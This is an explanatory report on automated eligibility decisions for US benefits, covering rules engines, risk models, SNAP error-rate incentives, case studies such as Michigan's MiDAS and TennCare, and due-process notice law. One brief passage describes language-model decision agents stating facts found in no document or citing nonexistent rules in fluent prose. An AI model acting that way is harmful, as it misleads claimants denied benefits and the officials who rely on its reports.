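# Automated benefit-eligibility decisions and the requirement that every denial cite its grounds

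## How a benefit claim is decided and where agents come in

An eligibility determination is a public agency's decision about whether a person meets the legal conditions for a benefit and, if so, how much they receive. State agencies in the United States have long used computers to make these decisions for food assistance, health coverage, unemployment pay and cash aid. More recently, several have added tools that rely on machine learning or on language models, the technology behind chatbots. A denial is any decision against the person, whether the agency refuses an application, ends a benefit or reduces one. These tools raise the question of what an agency must be able to show before one contributes to a denial.

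The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) gives low-income households a monthly sum for groceries. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees it, and state agencies take and decide applications. About 37.8 million people received SNAP in February 2026, 4.3 million fewer than a year earlier, according to Santa Cruz's *More Than 770,000 Children Are No Longer Receiving SNAP Benefits*. Medicaid is public health coverage for people with low incomes. States run it under federal rules and share its cost with the federal government. About 15.5 million enrollees have a disability, according to KFF Health News' *'I just wanted to give up'* (2026).

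### One claim from application to appeal

A home care worker with two children applies for SNAP after her hours fall. If she is eligible, she should be able to use the benefit within 30 days of filing, or within 7 if her need is urgent enough for expedited service, and in either case an eligibility worker must first interview someone in the household, as USDA's *Regulatory Basis for Interviews* sets out. Much of the fact-finding happens in the interview. A USDA toolkit for state interviewers has them go over what the applicant left blank, screen for exemptions, sort out inconsistent answers and list the proof the household still needs to provide.

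The agency then verifies the applicant's answers. Connecticut, for example, gives her a form called "Proofs We Need" and 10 days from the interview to return the documents. The home care worker would need to send pay stubs and perhaps a lease. The agency also compares her answers with other records it can search. If a pay stub never arrives, the agency may deny her claim for that reason alone, without finding that she earns too much.

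Once the agency has the facts, it applies the rules. The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, lists them in this order: who belongs to the household, where it lives, citizenship and immigration status, students, work requirements, what the household owns, and its income and deductions. Not all of this is arithmetic. For example, whether two adults who share a flat are one household depends on whether they buy food and cook together.

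Then comes the calculation. The monthly benefit is the maximum for a household of that size minus 30 percent of its net income, and net income is what remains after a set of deductions, one of which removes a fifth of earnings. So if a person or a program reads the home care worker's pay as $200 a month too high, the agency drops a fifth of the phantom income, counts the other $160, and pays her $48 a month too little. (The loss is larger if she also claims the deduction for high housing costs.)

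The agency sends her a written notice of the decision, the reasons for it and her right to challenge it. If she thinks the decision is wrong, she can ask for a fair hearing, an administrative appeal before an impartial official. If she is approved for benefits, she will go through much of the process again when her certification period runs out.

### Rules engines, statistical models and decision agents

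Three quite different kinds of software work on such a claim, and press reports tend to call all of them AI.

A rules engine is a program that applies written eligibility rules and always gives the same result for the same facts. It handles the rules and calculation stages, and the technology is old. Fast Company's *States are turning their public benefits systems over to AI* reports that TechTonic Justice, a nonprofit that studies AI in programs for low-income people, found that every state uses automation to determine Medicaid eligibility and that SNAP agencies use it too. At least 25 states have contracted with the consulting firm Deloitte to build or run such systems. If a programmer codes a rule wrongly or a worker enters a wrong fact, the engine produces the same wrong answer for everyone in the same position. KFF Health News found that Michigan's system, Bridges, had steered people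 with disabilities into narrower Medicaid coverage or denied them coverage altogether. Deloitte said it had found no anomalies causing routine denials of this kind, and the state said it knew of no systemic problem.

A statistical model scores each case on how likely it is, judging by past cases, to contain an error or fraud. Agencies use these models around verification, or just before or after a decision. The score doesn't apply any eligibility rule. A high score means that the case resembles others that had errors or fraud, though it may contain neither. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, described the main difficulty in States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026): fraud is rare, so programmers have little data to work from and the tools produce many false positives and false negatives. When fraud is rare, even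 a good model can produce mostly false flags. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 households are cheating, and that a model catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. It flags 495 honest households along with the 90, so about five in six flags are false.

A decision agent is software built on a language model that handles several steps of a case, such as reading documents, querying records and proposing or issuing a decision. In principle, it could work at every stage of the home care worker's claim. Microsoft's *Improve benefits eligibility determination and distribution with AI automations* describes a multi-agent design that covers intake, verification, the eligibility decision and payment. This is a vendor's design and doesn't show that any agency has built such a system. An agent can make errors that a rules engine cannot. It can misread a scanned pay stub, state a fact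 that appears in no document, or cite a rule that does not exist, all in fluent prose. A mistake in an early step carries through to later ones. An agent may also treat two identical files differently.

Many language-model tools do much less than this. In May 2026 Code for America (2026), a civic technology nonprofit, announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic to build tools for SNAP caseworkers on Anthropic's Claude models. Caseworkers still handle the cases themselves. The first tool, a "Policy Navigator", answers questions about federal, state and county SNAP policy, and the partners plan others to help review documents and draft letters.

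### The error rate that states are trying to lower

Much of the current buying stems from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law that President Trump signed in July 2025, which gives states more reason to cut SNAP payment errors and less federal money for the staff who would do it. Until now the federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits. From fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027, states must pay a share that depends on their payment error rate. A state below 6 percent pays nothing, a state from 6 up to 8 percent pays 5 percent of benefits, one from 8 up to 10 percent pays 10 percent, and one at 10 percent or more pays 15 percent, according to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026). States above 13.32 percent get a temporary delay. On the fiscal 2025 figures, 35 states may have to pay. The law also cuts the federal share of states'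 administrative costs from 50 to 25 percent beginning in fiscal 2027, according to USDA's *SNAP Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025* (2025).

What goes into the rate matters a good deal. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, give the calculation. Reviewers draw a sample of participating households, work out what each should have received, and ignore differences of up to $58 a month (the fiscal 2026 tolerance). Then:

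payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) ÷ total benefits paid

The error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together instead of subtracting one from the other. It does not measure fraud, since USDA describes most errors as unintentional.

The payment error rate does not count outright denials of eligible applicants. If the state underpays the home care worker by $48, the error is below the tolerance and does not count, but a $70 underpayment counts in full. If the state approves her when she is ineligible, her whole benefit counts, but if it denies her when she is eligible, nothing counts because she never becomes a participating household. USDA tracks such mistakes through a separate "case and procedural error rate", for which reviewers sample cases where the state denied, suspended or terminated benefits. However, the state's share of the bill depends only on the payment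 error rate.

A state worried about its budget thus has a reason to resolve doubtful cases against the applicant. Even if no one intends it, a model trained to find payment errors and a manager whose target is the payment error rate will both push that way unless someone also measures the denials. Arizona offers a warning. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump’s One Big Beautiful Bill has cut food assistance for millions* reports that the state's SNAP rolls fell by half, a loss of nearly 500,000 people, after it stepped up its vetting under the new law. The agency also lost staff in the same period, and the law had tightened eligibility, so the figures cannot show how many of those people still qualified.

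AEI's *SNAP’s new cost share requirement is a blunt but necessary tool* (2026) defends the cost share, pointing out that the national error rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal 2025, compared with an average of 6.6 percent in 2017–2019, and that states stand to owe nearly $11 billion if they do not lower it. That is a good reason to want fewer errors, but lowering the rate does nothing for an applicant whose wrongful refusal is not counted in it.

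A state also can't be sure that better work will lower its measured payment error rate. Michigan's rate was 9.89 percent in fiscal 2025 (McClallen, 2026, *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*), about a tenth of a point below the cutoff for the 15 percent tier. The samples are small, and Bauer and Schanzenbach put the average standard error of a state's rate at about 1.1 points, ten times that distance.

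### What the tools in use flag, recommend or decide

Rebecca Plevin's investigation for Proof News, "As Trump Overhauls Food Stamps, States Turn to AI for Help", gives the fullest picture of SNAP tools in late 2026. She discussed it on Marketplace, and Blake's Newsweek article, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, relays its main findings.

Michigan's tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), combines AI with rules-based indicators to flag possible errors or inconsistencies in a case before the state approves it. The state told States Newsroom that its case reader runs on Google's Vertex AI platform. A separate program scans documents such as pay stubs and enters the figures, which staff can verify. The department says eligibility specialists remain responsible for every decision.

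David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told a state Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that the tool had done 17,500 case reads in three months and caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* reports that he attributed that sum to about 1,500 of the reads, or roughly $100 a case, while Blake attributes it to all 17,500, or about $9 a case. The $150,000 is the agency's own figure for potential errors, and Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case, so nobody outside the department can tell whether the tool works well. The ACLU of Michigan has asked for records on its accuracy, including how it handles complicated applications and those of people whose first language is not English.

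Nevada bought a statistical model from the analytics company SAS for about $1 million. According to SAS (2026), the model ranks the state's benefit determinations each month by the likelihood of an error and the money at stake, so that workers know which to review first. SAS says that caseworkers using it identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months. That figure leaves out underpayments, where households receive less than they are owed. Nevada has said that the system has led to no erroneous denials or delays. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027. In both states, the model flags and ranks cases, and officials say that workers make the decisions.

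Florida's legislature approved $4 million for a vendor that would use machine learning to bring the SNAP error rate below 6 percent. Garcia, in *Florida may hire an AI vendor to help decide which hungry families*, read the five-sentence budget provision and could not tell whether the software would only flag cases for human review or could decide eligibility itself. Legislators cut from the final budget the nearly $50 million that the agency had sought to modernise the ageing system that applies the eligibility rules. Seven members of Congress wrote in August 2026 to question the reliance on technology they called "relatively unproven".

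Federal regulations limit what Florida could do. Under the rules in the eCFR, state merit-system employees must conduct SNAP interviews, and people from outside the agency may not certify applicants, with a few exceptions. The rules refer to people and do not mention software. They also refer to certifying applicants, so there is some room to argue that they do not cover software that only denies them.

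Nevada's plan for unemployment benefit appeals is the clearest case of a tool meant to recommend an outcome. According to Fast Company, the state planned to have a Google system analyse transcripts of appeal hearings and advise the judges whether the person should receive benefits.

Under the 2025 law, adults who became eligible for Medicaid through the Affordable Care Act must work, do other qualifying activities or prove that they are exempt, and states must check their eligibility at least twice a year. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026) reports that 44 state programs face these checks by January 2027, that six agencies have committed to AI tools and that 21 more are considering them. It summarises a *JAMA Health Forum* article by Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy, who say that language models are good at finding specific facts in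 scanned pay stubs or doctors' handwritten notes, and that software could approve people automatically where the data are clear. They think it is riskier to let AI decide "medical frailty", an exemption that depends on whether a condition significantly impairs a person's ability to work or volunteer. They also expect that states using predictive tools will have to choose between guarding against dropping eligible people and guarding against federal penalties for keeping ineligible ones.

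Industry guidance is stricter about denials than about approvals. The nonbinding *Use Case Best Practice Guide* from the National Association of Community Health Centers (NACHC) advises states to prohibit fully automated denials and disenrollments, to keep audit trails of inputs, rule versions and human overrides, and never to let missing data default to a denial.

None of these accounts documents a decision agent issuing final denials on its own. That finding deserves some caution, because it rests largely on what agencies and vendors have told reporters, and a worker with a heavy caseload may accept a flag without checking it. Still, the tools in use in late 2026 mostly support the decision without making it, and the software closest to making it is the old rules engine.

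### The two-part safeguard

Before agents move any closer to the decision, one proposed safeguard would require every denial to cite the rule and the facts it rests on. It would also require every decision to pass through a separate layer of software that applies the eligibility rules and that the agent can neither change nor skip. This design rule has partial precedents in law but does not come from any single statute or standard. In the home care worker's case, an agent might read her documents and propose to refuse her because she earns too much. The rules layer would run the income test itself on the recorded facts, and no notice would go out unless it named the income limit, the income the agency counted, and the pay stubs that figure came from.

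## Kinds of denial and how automated ones go wrong

How much a cited reason would help the home care worker depends on the kind of denial she gets and where the mistake behind it occurred.

### Refusal, termination, reduction and repayment

An applicant who is refused has no benefit to keep while she appeals, and if she was never sure she qualified, she may assume a wrong refusal is correct.

A termination ends a benefit that someone already relies on. *A.M.C. v. Smith*, a class action against Tennessee's Medicaid program, TennCare, produced a detailed record of terminations that went wrong. The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) describes what happened to each plaintiff after TennCare moved its 1.4 million enrollees to a new computer system in 2019. Carlissa Caudill, who has severe lung disease, wrongly lost her coverage for two months. TennCare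 later backdated it, but that couldn't make up for the care she had missed because she couldn't pay for it. People facing termination have one protection that refused applicants lack. In Tennessee, they can keep their coverage during an appeal if they file it within 20 days.

A reduction can be easy to miss, like the $48 a month that the home care worker lost to a misread pay stub, or it can be ruinous. TennCare kept covering Curtis Amos, who is paralysed and needs 11 hours of nursing a day, but told him to pay his entire disability benefit, $1,253 a month, towards his care. On appeal, TennCare found that it had relied on incorrect data.

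An agency demands repayment when it decides that it should not have paid a past benefit. It sometimes adds penalties, and the recipient has usually spent the money. A wrongful refusal leaves a household without help, while a wrongful demand for repayment can also leave it in debt.

A procedural denial is a refusal or termination over a missing form, document or interview, where the agency never finds that the person is ineligible. These are very common. From March 2020 to April 2023, a pandemic rule stopped states from removing most people from Medicaid, and when it lapsed the states had to recheck everyone. Tolbert and Corallo (2024), in *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes*, written for the health policy organisation KFF, count more than 56 million people who kept their coverage and more than 25 million who lost it. Of those who lost it, 69 percent, or about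 17 million, did so for procedural reasons. States tried more outreach, but about two-thirds of terminations were still procedural in the twelfth month, according to KFF's *How Did Medicaid Renewal Outcomes Change During the Unwinding?*

Nobody knows how many of those 17 million still qualified. Some had probably found a job with insurance and ignored the form. Others had no other coverage. The Hill's *Nearly one-quarter of adults booted from Medicaid are still uninsured, survey finds* reports that in a KFF survey, seven in ten adults who lost Medicaid became uninsured at the time, and nearly a quarter were still uninsured when surveyed. Those figures rest on only about 240 people. A citation requirement does little in these cases, because "You did not return your renewal form" gives a rule and a fact that can both be correct even if the person is fully entitled to the benefit.

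### Six kinds of error

Wrong decisions can start at any stage of a claim. The home care worker could meet any of these errors:

| Error | How it could reach her |
| --- | --- |
| A wrong fact | The agency records her pay as $200 a month too high. |
| A wrong match between person and record | Another woman's wages land in her file because the two share a name and a birth date. |
| The wrong rule chosen | A worker treats her as an adult without children and holds her to that group's work requirement. |
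| The right rule misapplied | The worker uses the right formula but forgets the deduction for earnings. |
| A misencoded rule | The program deducts a tenth of earnings where the law allows a fifth, and does so for every household in the state. |
| A decision never properly communicated | The notice goes to an old address, or arrives without a reason that she can check. |

The categories overlap, and one error often leads to another, but separating them is useful because a citation requirement would affect each differently. It would prevent some errors, because the agency would have to cite grounds that it doesn't have. It would not prevent others but would expose them to a reader who knows the facts, as the home care worker knows her own pay. It would neither prevent nor expose the rest.

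### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 and used it to determine whether people had obtained unemployment pay by fraud. The system ran without human backup until August 2015 and reviewed claims from as early as 2007, according to Government Technology.

In a 2019 ruling, the federal Sixth Circuit appeals court set out the claimants' account of the process. MiDAS looked for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. It spread a person's earnings evenly over a calendar quarter, so someone who had worked until a layoff could appear to have kept working while drawing benefits. (Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged incomes in a similar way.) The system then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people had stopped checking, and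 treated anyone who failed to answer within ten days as having committed fraud.

On that account, MiDAS combined three of the errors in the table. The averaged earnings were wrong facts. The rule that treated a failure to answer as fraud was misencoded, because fraud requires intent and a person who never saw the question has shown none. The agency also failed to communicate with the people it accused.

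The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people were under review. The computer alone had decided more than 20,000 of them. The best-known figure, that 93 percent of the computer's accusations were false, came from an internal review, as WCMU's *State Supreme Court to hear case involving thousands of Michigan residents* (2018) reported. The Contrarian's opinion piece *The Algorithm Said No* mistakenly credits it to an audit. In *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, the engineer Robert Charette gave a later tally covering more cases, in which 85 percent of the computer-only findings were wrong.

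Appeals, lawsuits, local television reports and state auditors exposed the errors. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Michigan Public reports that more than 1,000 of the accused declared bankruptcy because they could not pay.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped computer-only fraud findings in August 2015 and made the change binding in a 2017 settlement of a federal suit, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The Michigan Supreme Court let a separate class action proceed in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). In January 2024, more than eight years after the practice ended, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of under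 $7,000 each, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

MiDAS is the case where a strict citation rule would probably have helped most. If the agency had needed to cite a fact for each part of the legal definition of fraud, it would have had nothing to cite for intent, and thousands of accusations would have been stopped. A looser rule would have let it cite the fraud statute and a dollar amount. Even that might have exposed some errors, since a claimant who saw earnings listed for weeks when she had no job would have known the figure was wrong. A citation can't help someone who never sees the notice, however. In April 2016, state auditors concluded that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them, as FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*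 (2016) reported.

The same software also made mistakes in claimants' favour. State auditors later found, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, that the agency had misprogrammed MiDAS and set fraud penalties too low about half the time, possibly missing $840 million. People don't appeal a penalty for being too small, so an agency has to find such errors by testing the program.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

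Automation played a smaller part in the Dutch childcare allowance scandal than people commonly think. The Netherlands pays parents the allowance in advance and settles the exact amount after the year ends. From 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, used a self-learning model to pick out claims that looked risky. Amnesty International showed in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model counted a parent's lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and that the officials who reviewed high-scoring claims had no information on why a claim had scored high.

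Those officials applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the fees, which might be a few hundred euros, could have to repay the whole year's allowance. For some families that came to tens of thousands of euros. Early official estimates put the number of parents affected at about 26,000, and the number grew as more came forward.

A lawyer for some of the parents, the national ombudsman and journalists had warned about the problem for years before a parliamentary committee published its inquiry report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. The committee blamed the tax authority, the ministers in charge, the parliament that had passed such a harsh law, and the administrative courts that had upheld it. The government resigned the following month and promised each wronged parent at least €30,000.

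The central error looks like a misapplied rule, but it is hard to classify because the country's highest administrative court agreed with the tax authority's reading of the law until October 2019. Before then, an official could have cited both the statute and a line of judgments for every demand, so citing the rule would not have corrected the error. Citing the facts would have helped more, because parents often could not find out what they were supposed to have done wrong. A letter that set a missing €300 beside a demand for €20,000 would have shown anyone how disproportionate the demand was.

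Citing every ground for the demand would not have revealed the model's use of citizenship, because the score determined whom officials investigated but was not a legal ground for reclaiming the money.

### Indiana's automated welfare system

In 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernise how it decided claims for food stamps, Medicaid and cash aid. Applicants used to deal with a local caseworker who knew their file. Under the new system they sent documents to a central scanning office and phoned a call centre, where whoever was free picked up the task. If a document went missing or a call didn't connect, the state could deny the claim for "failure to cooperate".

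Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, reports in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that Indiana issued more than a million denials from 2006 to 2008, 54 percent more than in the previous three years. A recession began during that period and brought in more applications, so the system did not cause all of the increase. The recession less easily explains the rise she reports in the state's food stamp error rate, from 5.9 percent in 2006 to 19.4 percent in 2008. Most of that rise came from wrongful denials.

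The system made factual errors, such as leaving a document out of a file when the applicant had sent it, and communicated its decisions poorly. In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the Indiana Supreme Court held that the state's notices violated due process because they did not explain enough. An applicant told that she had failed to cooperate could not tell which document the state was missing. Governor Mitch Daniels had already cancelled the contract in 2009 after complaints from applicants and legislators, and the state restored more contact with local caseworkers.

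Citing the specific missing document would have exposed many of these denials, because an applicant with a copy could have sent it again. It would not have helped Omega Young, a cancer patient whose story The Contrarian retells. Indiana cut off her benefits because she missed an appointment while she was in the hospital, and she won her appeal the day after she died. A notice citing the missed appointment would have been accurate, but the state needed to know why she had missed it.

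### Texas and Tennessee

Deloitte built the eligibility systems of both Texas and Tennessee. The evidence of wrongful automated denials in Texas is thin. The Contrarian reports that Robert Austin was living in a car in El Paso with his young daughter in December 2022 when the state denied them food stamps, cash aid and Medicaid for her, although they qualified. Legal aid lawyers blamed the Deloitte system and said it had wrongly denied thousands of people. The article does not explain the defect or how many families got their benefits back, so the case can't be confidently placed in the table, and it is unclear whether a citation would have caught the mistake.

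Tolbert and Corallo report that Texas removed more than half of the people it rechecked after the pandemic, and that it completed no more than 11 percent of its renewals automatically, using data it already had. Part of the problem may be that Texas automates too few approvals.

Tennessee's system went to trial. The Tennessee Eligibility Determination System, or TEDS, is a rules engine. Medicaid is hard to encode because Tennessee has more than 40 categories of eligibility, each with its own conditions, and a person needs to fit only one. A program can be right about every other category and still wrongly cut someone off. The findings of the District Court include an example of nearly every error in the table:

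- **Wrong fact.** TEDS failed to register that Caudill and another plaintiff, Johnny Walker, received Supplemental Security Income, federal cash aid that by itself entitled them to coverage.
- **Wrong match.** TennCare merged DiJuana Davis's family with another family that had the same case number, and sent her mail to the wrong address. When she didn't answer letters she had never received, TEDS ended coverage for her and her five children. She missed an operation that TennCare had approved. By the time she had coverage again she was pregnant and could not have it, and she went on to have serious complications.
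- **Wrong rule chosen.** Michael Hill qualified in a category for people disabled since before age 22, which does not count their Social Security income. TEDS put him in a category that ignores only part of it, and found his income too high.
- **Right rule misapplied.** A worker looked for Patrick Guyton's disability marker in the "normal place", did not find it, and concluded that he belonged elsewhere. His mother then wrote the correct information on a form, and TennCare sent a termination notice anyway. (This is close to a wrong fact as well.)
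- **Misencoded rule.** When TennCare gave parents Transitional Medicaid, temporary coverage for families whose earnings have risen, their children should have received it automatically. A defect in TEDS left out the two older Turner children.
- **Decision not properly communicated.** TEDS saved only one of two addresses for a newborn, Elijah Love, and sent the notice of his coverage there. The notice gave the wrong start date, and his mother ended up with a bill of more than $2,600 from the pediatrician.

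Until December 2022, TennCare's notices all cited the same 95-page chapter of eligibility rules. More than 179,000 people received notices with this citation. The official in charge of eligibility admitted that federal law called for a specific citation, and said that TennCare had put other system changes first. In August 2024 the court ruled that these notices violated the Medicaid Act and due process, and that the failure to consider disability categories violated the Americans with Disabilities Act. It also found that the standard assurance that TennCare had looked at "different kinds of coverage" was untrue for people in categories that TEDS could not reliably check.

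A proper citation would have helped some of the plaintiffs. If TennCare had told Caudill that it was ending her coverage because she did not receive Supplemental Security Income, she would have seen the mistake at once. Hill's notice said that he earned too much for "the kind of TennCare Medicaid" he could get, but it did not name the kind. The name would have given his sister something to challenge, though it might not have got him a quick answer. His lawyers sent TennCare evidence of the correct category in June 2019, but TennCare did not put him in it until April 2020.

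A citation would have changed little for the Turners and Davis. TennCare told the Turners that it had not received information it had asked for, which was true but incomplete. The program had failed to run a rule, and the notice would not have revealed this because a notice lists only the rules an agency applied. Davis's notice would still have gone to another family's address even if it had cited every fact and regulation correctly.

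People found these errors mostly by appealing. From March 2019 to October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals over terminations and renewals and resolved 84 percent of them in the person's favour without a hearing. That figure measures how often TennCare reversed itself when challenged, not how often the system erred, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal and some supplied missing papers along the way. Walker's lawyers wrote on October 10, 2019, and TennCare admitted the error the next day, eleven weeks after it had cut him off.

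The first round of rulings in 2024 left the remedy undecided. The judge sent the parties to mediation and put off deciding on an injunction, according to Fierce Healthcare's *TennCare violated healthcare rights of Tennessee Medicaid beneficiaries, judge rules*. The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) confirmed that the August ruling was not final and could not be appealed. TennCare had meanwhile fixed some problems. From 2020, it asked the Social Security Administration to confirm that a person's income support had stopped before ending coverage on that basis.

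### How often people get it wrong

Caseworkers make many of the same mistakes. In Tennessee, a call-centre worker left a word out of an address while taking a new application for Journey Cottle, a girl with leukaemia who had already lost her coverage. TennCare then sent its next request for information to the wrong place. Another worker told Davis she could only reapply, when she could have appealed. Almost half of the 6,706 appeals that reached a hearing took more than 90 days to get there.

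The volume of work is a strong argument for software. Before the pandemic, TennCare handled about 100,000 renewals and 200,000 other rechecks a month. Its older systems could not decide eligibility on their own, while TEDS can often approve a case overnight. Tolbert and Corallo report that 61 percent of people nationwide who kept Medicaid in the post-pandemic reviews were renewed automatically, without having to return a form or wait for a caseworker.

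Good measurements of human error are scarce and hard to compare. Indiana's 5.9 percent error rate in 2006, when the system relied mainly on local caseworkers, was less than a third of the rate two years later. The national SNAP payment error rate combines mistakes by workers, applicants and software. In Michigan, Charette reports that 44 percent of fraud findings with some staff involvement were wrong, about half the rate for the computer alone. But the computer had picked out those cases too, so the 44 percent is less a measure of how caseworkers do by themselves than of how often they fail to catch the computer's false accusations.

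These numbers are a reason to treat automated approvals and automated denials differently, though they don't show whether people or programs are more accurate overall. If a program wrongly renews someone's Medicaid, the state pays for coverage it didn't owe. Wrongly ending the coverage may leave a sick person without care, and she has to discover and prove the mistake herself.

Once someone finds an error, it is faster to correct in software than among caseworkers. Correcting one line of code fixes every later case, while retraining a thousand caseworkers is slow. An agency with good records can also reopen the earlier cases. TennCare could not do so for the families it had put in the wrong household during the move to TEDS, because it had no way of identifying them. It relied on them to appeal or apply again.

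## What due process requires a denial notice to say

The families whom TennCare had put in the wrong household could appeal only if its letters gave them enough information to see that something was wrong. American courts have held that the state must provide such information under due process, the constitutional guarantee of notice and a chance to be heard before the state takes away a protected interest.

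### From the right to object to the duty to disclose

The argument has four steps:

1. A person who already receives a benefit under the law has a protected interest in it.
2. The state may not take it away without giving her a real chance to object.
3. She cannot object usefully unless she knows what the decision rests on.
4. So the state must tell her what it rests on.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court considered New York City's practice of ending people's welfare payments and offering them a full hearing only afterwards. The Court reasoned that welfare is more like property than charity for people who meet the legal conditions, and that someone who needs the money for food can't wait for a hearing. It required the city to hold the hearing first and to give "timely and adequate notice detailing the reasons for a proposed termination". *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) later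 held that due process protects a person's interest in a benefit only if existing rules support their claim to it, and that a mere hope of receiving it isn't enough.

The link between notice and objection comes from an older case about trust funds, *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950). A New York bank asked a court to approve its handling of a pool of small trusts, which would stop the beneficiaries from suing over it later. The bank told them about the proceeding only through a newspaper advertisement. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough for beneficiaries whose addresses the bank had. Notice must be reasonably calculated, in all the circumstances, to inform people of the proceeding and give them an opportunity to object. The dispute was over whether the notice would reach people, but a notice they receive and can't understand doesn't give them much opportunity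 to object either. In *Kapps v. Wing* (2005), a case about home energy aid in New York, the Second Circuit appeals court explained that claimants who don't know the basis of a decision can't tell whether to challenge it, let alone how.

Courts often use the three-factor test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much the state must disclose. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk that the current procedure will wrongly take it away (and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk), and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

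Suppose the home care worker is already receiving SNAP, and the state proposes to end it because someone misread a pay stub. Her interest is her family's food. She is the most likely to notice that the state has her income $200 too high, so printing the figure would lower the risk of error considerably. The state would need to add only one line to a letter it already sends, provided that its software has kept the figure. The test does not always favour the claimant. In George Eldridge's own case, the Court let the government end his disability benefits without a prior hearing, partly because the agency already gave recipients its reasons and a summary of the evidence, and let them see their files.

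The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a letter must state the basis of a decision because the person needs to know it. She might learn it in some other way. In *Goldberg*, New York City sent people a letter and also had a caseworker meet them to discuss the problem, and the Court found nothing wrong with that combination. An agency that explains its decisions to anyone who asks can therefore argue that a short notice is enough.

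First-time applicants have a less certain claim to due process. The Supreme Court has never held that someone who has only applied for a benefit has a protected interest in it. Several federal appeals courts have held this, reasoning that if a state must pay everyone who meets the conditions, it owes the benefit to a qualified applicant as much as to a current recipient. Examples are *Kapps* and the Sixth Circuit's decision on TennCare applicants in *Hamby v. Neel* (2004). If the state refuses the home care worker's first claim, her constitutional right to an explanation may therefore depend on where she lives, though statutes and regulations may still require the agency to give reasons.

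### A database match in Michigan

The Sixth Circuit applied the argument to an automated denial in *Barry v. Lyon* (2016). Michigan's welfare department compared its food assistance rolls with a police database and disqualified anyone who seemed to have an outstanding felony warrant. It cut off Walter Barry, a man with a developmental disability, because of a warrant in his name for a crime committed by someone who had used his identity.

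The department told recipients that they had a "criminal justice disqualification" but gave no details of the warrant. The court held that this violated due process because recipients could not tell from the notice why the state thought they were ineligible. It also held that the policy broke federal law, which disqualifies people fleeing from justice, not everyone with an open warrant.

A notice that gave the date and place of the alleged crime would have helped Barry show that he had not committed it. Someone with a real but forgotten warrant would also have needed the notice to quote the federal rule about fleeing. She or a legal aid lawyer could then have noticed that the state had only a record of a warrant and no evidence that she was fleeing.

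Michigan's notices failed because the reason they gave was too vague. Florida's notices are a harder case because they sometimes gave the right reason and still left people unable to find the mistake.

### How Florida produced its notices

Florida's Department of Children and Families decides who qualifies for Medicaid. In August 2023, while the department was rechecking the eligibility of more than four million people after a pandemic-era rule lapsed, several enrollees filed the class action now called *Chianne D. v. Harris*. Judge Marcia Morales Howard of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held a six-day trial in July and August 2024 and issued her ruling, *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law*, on January 6, 2026.

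The class consists of people whom the state found to earn too much for Medicaid and whose notices omitted both the income it had counted and the limit it had applied. State records showed that 497,918 people lost Medicaid because of income between March 2023 and March 2024 and had not regained it by the end of that period. Many of them may well have earned too much. The plaintiffs had dropped a claim under the Medicaid Act before the ruling, so they relied on due process alone.

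The department ran its decisions through a mainframe that dates from 1991. A caseworker reviewed the data, and the mainframe applied the rules. If it found someone's income too high, it then tested her for the Medically Needy program, which pays nothing in a given month until she has incurred a set amount of medical bills. In doing so, it deleted the Medicaid calculation she had just failed, including the income limit and the income figure compared with it. It kept the underlying data but not the result that a notice would need to cite.

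The deletion also removed the code for "income too high", so the caseworker had to enter a reason by hand. Caseworkers handled about 400 to 600 cases a month and did not see the notices before they went out. They had 86 ineligibility codes, each with fixed wording, and little training in what the codes meant.

The department told many people who had lost full Medicaid because of their income that they were "receiving the same type of assistance from another program". The other program was Medically Needy, which department officials testified is not the same type of assistance. A different notice code produced only the sentence "Eligibility requirements not met". Another produced a statement that no one in the household was eligible because of "income and/or a change in your household circumstances". When a lawyer asked Tonyaleah Veltkamp, a senior official, how a recipient could tell from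 this which requirement she no longer met, Veltkamp said that recipients "wouldn't be able to know".

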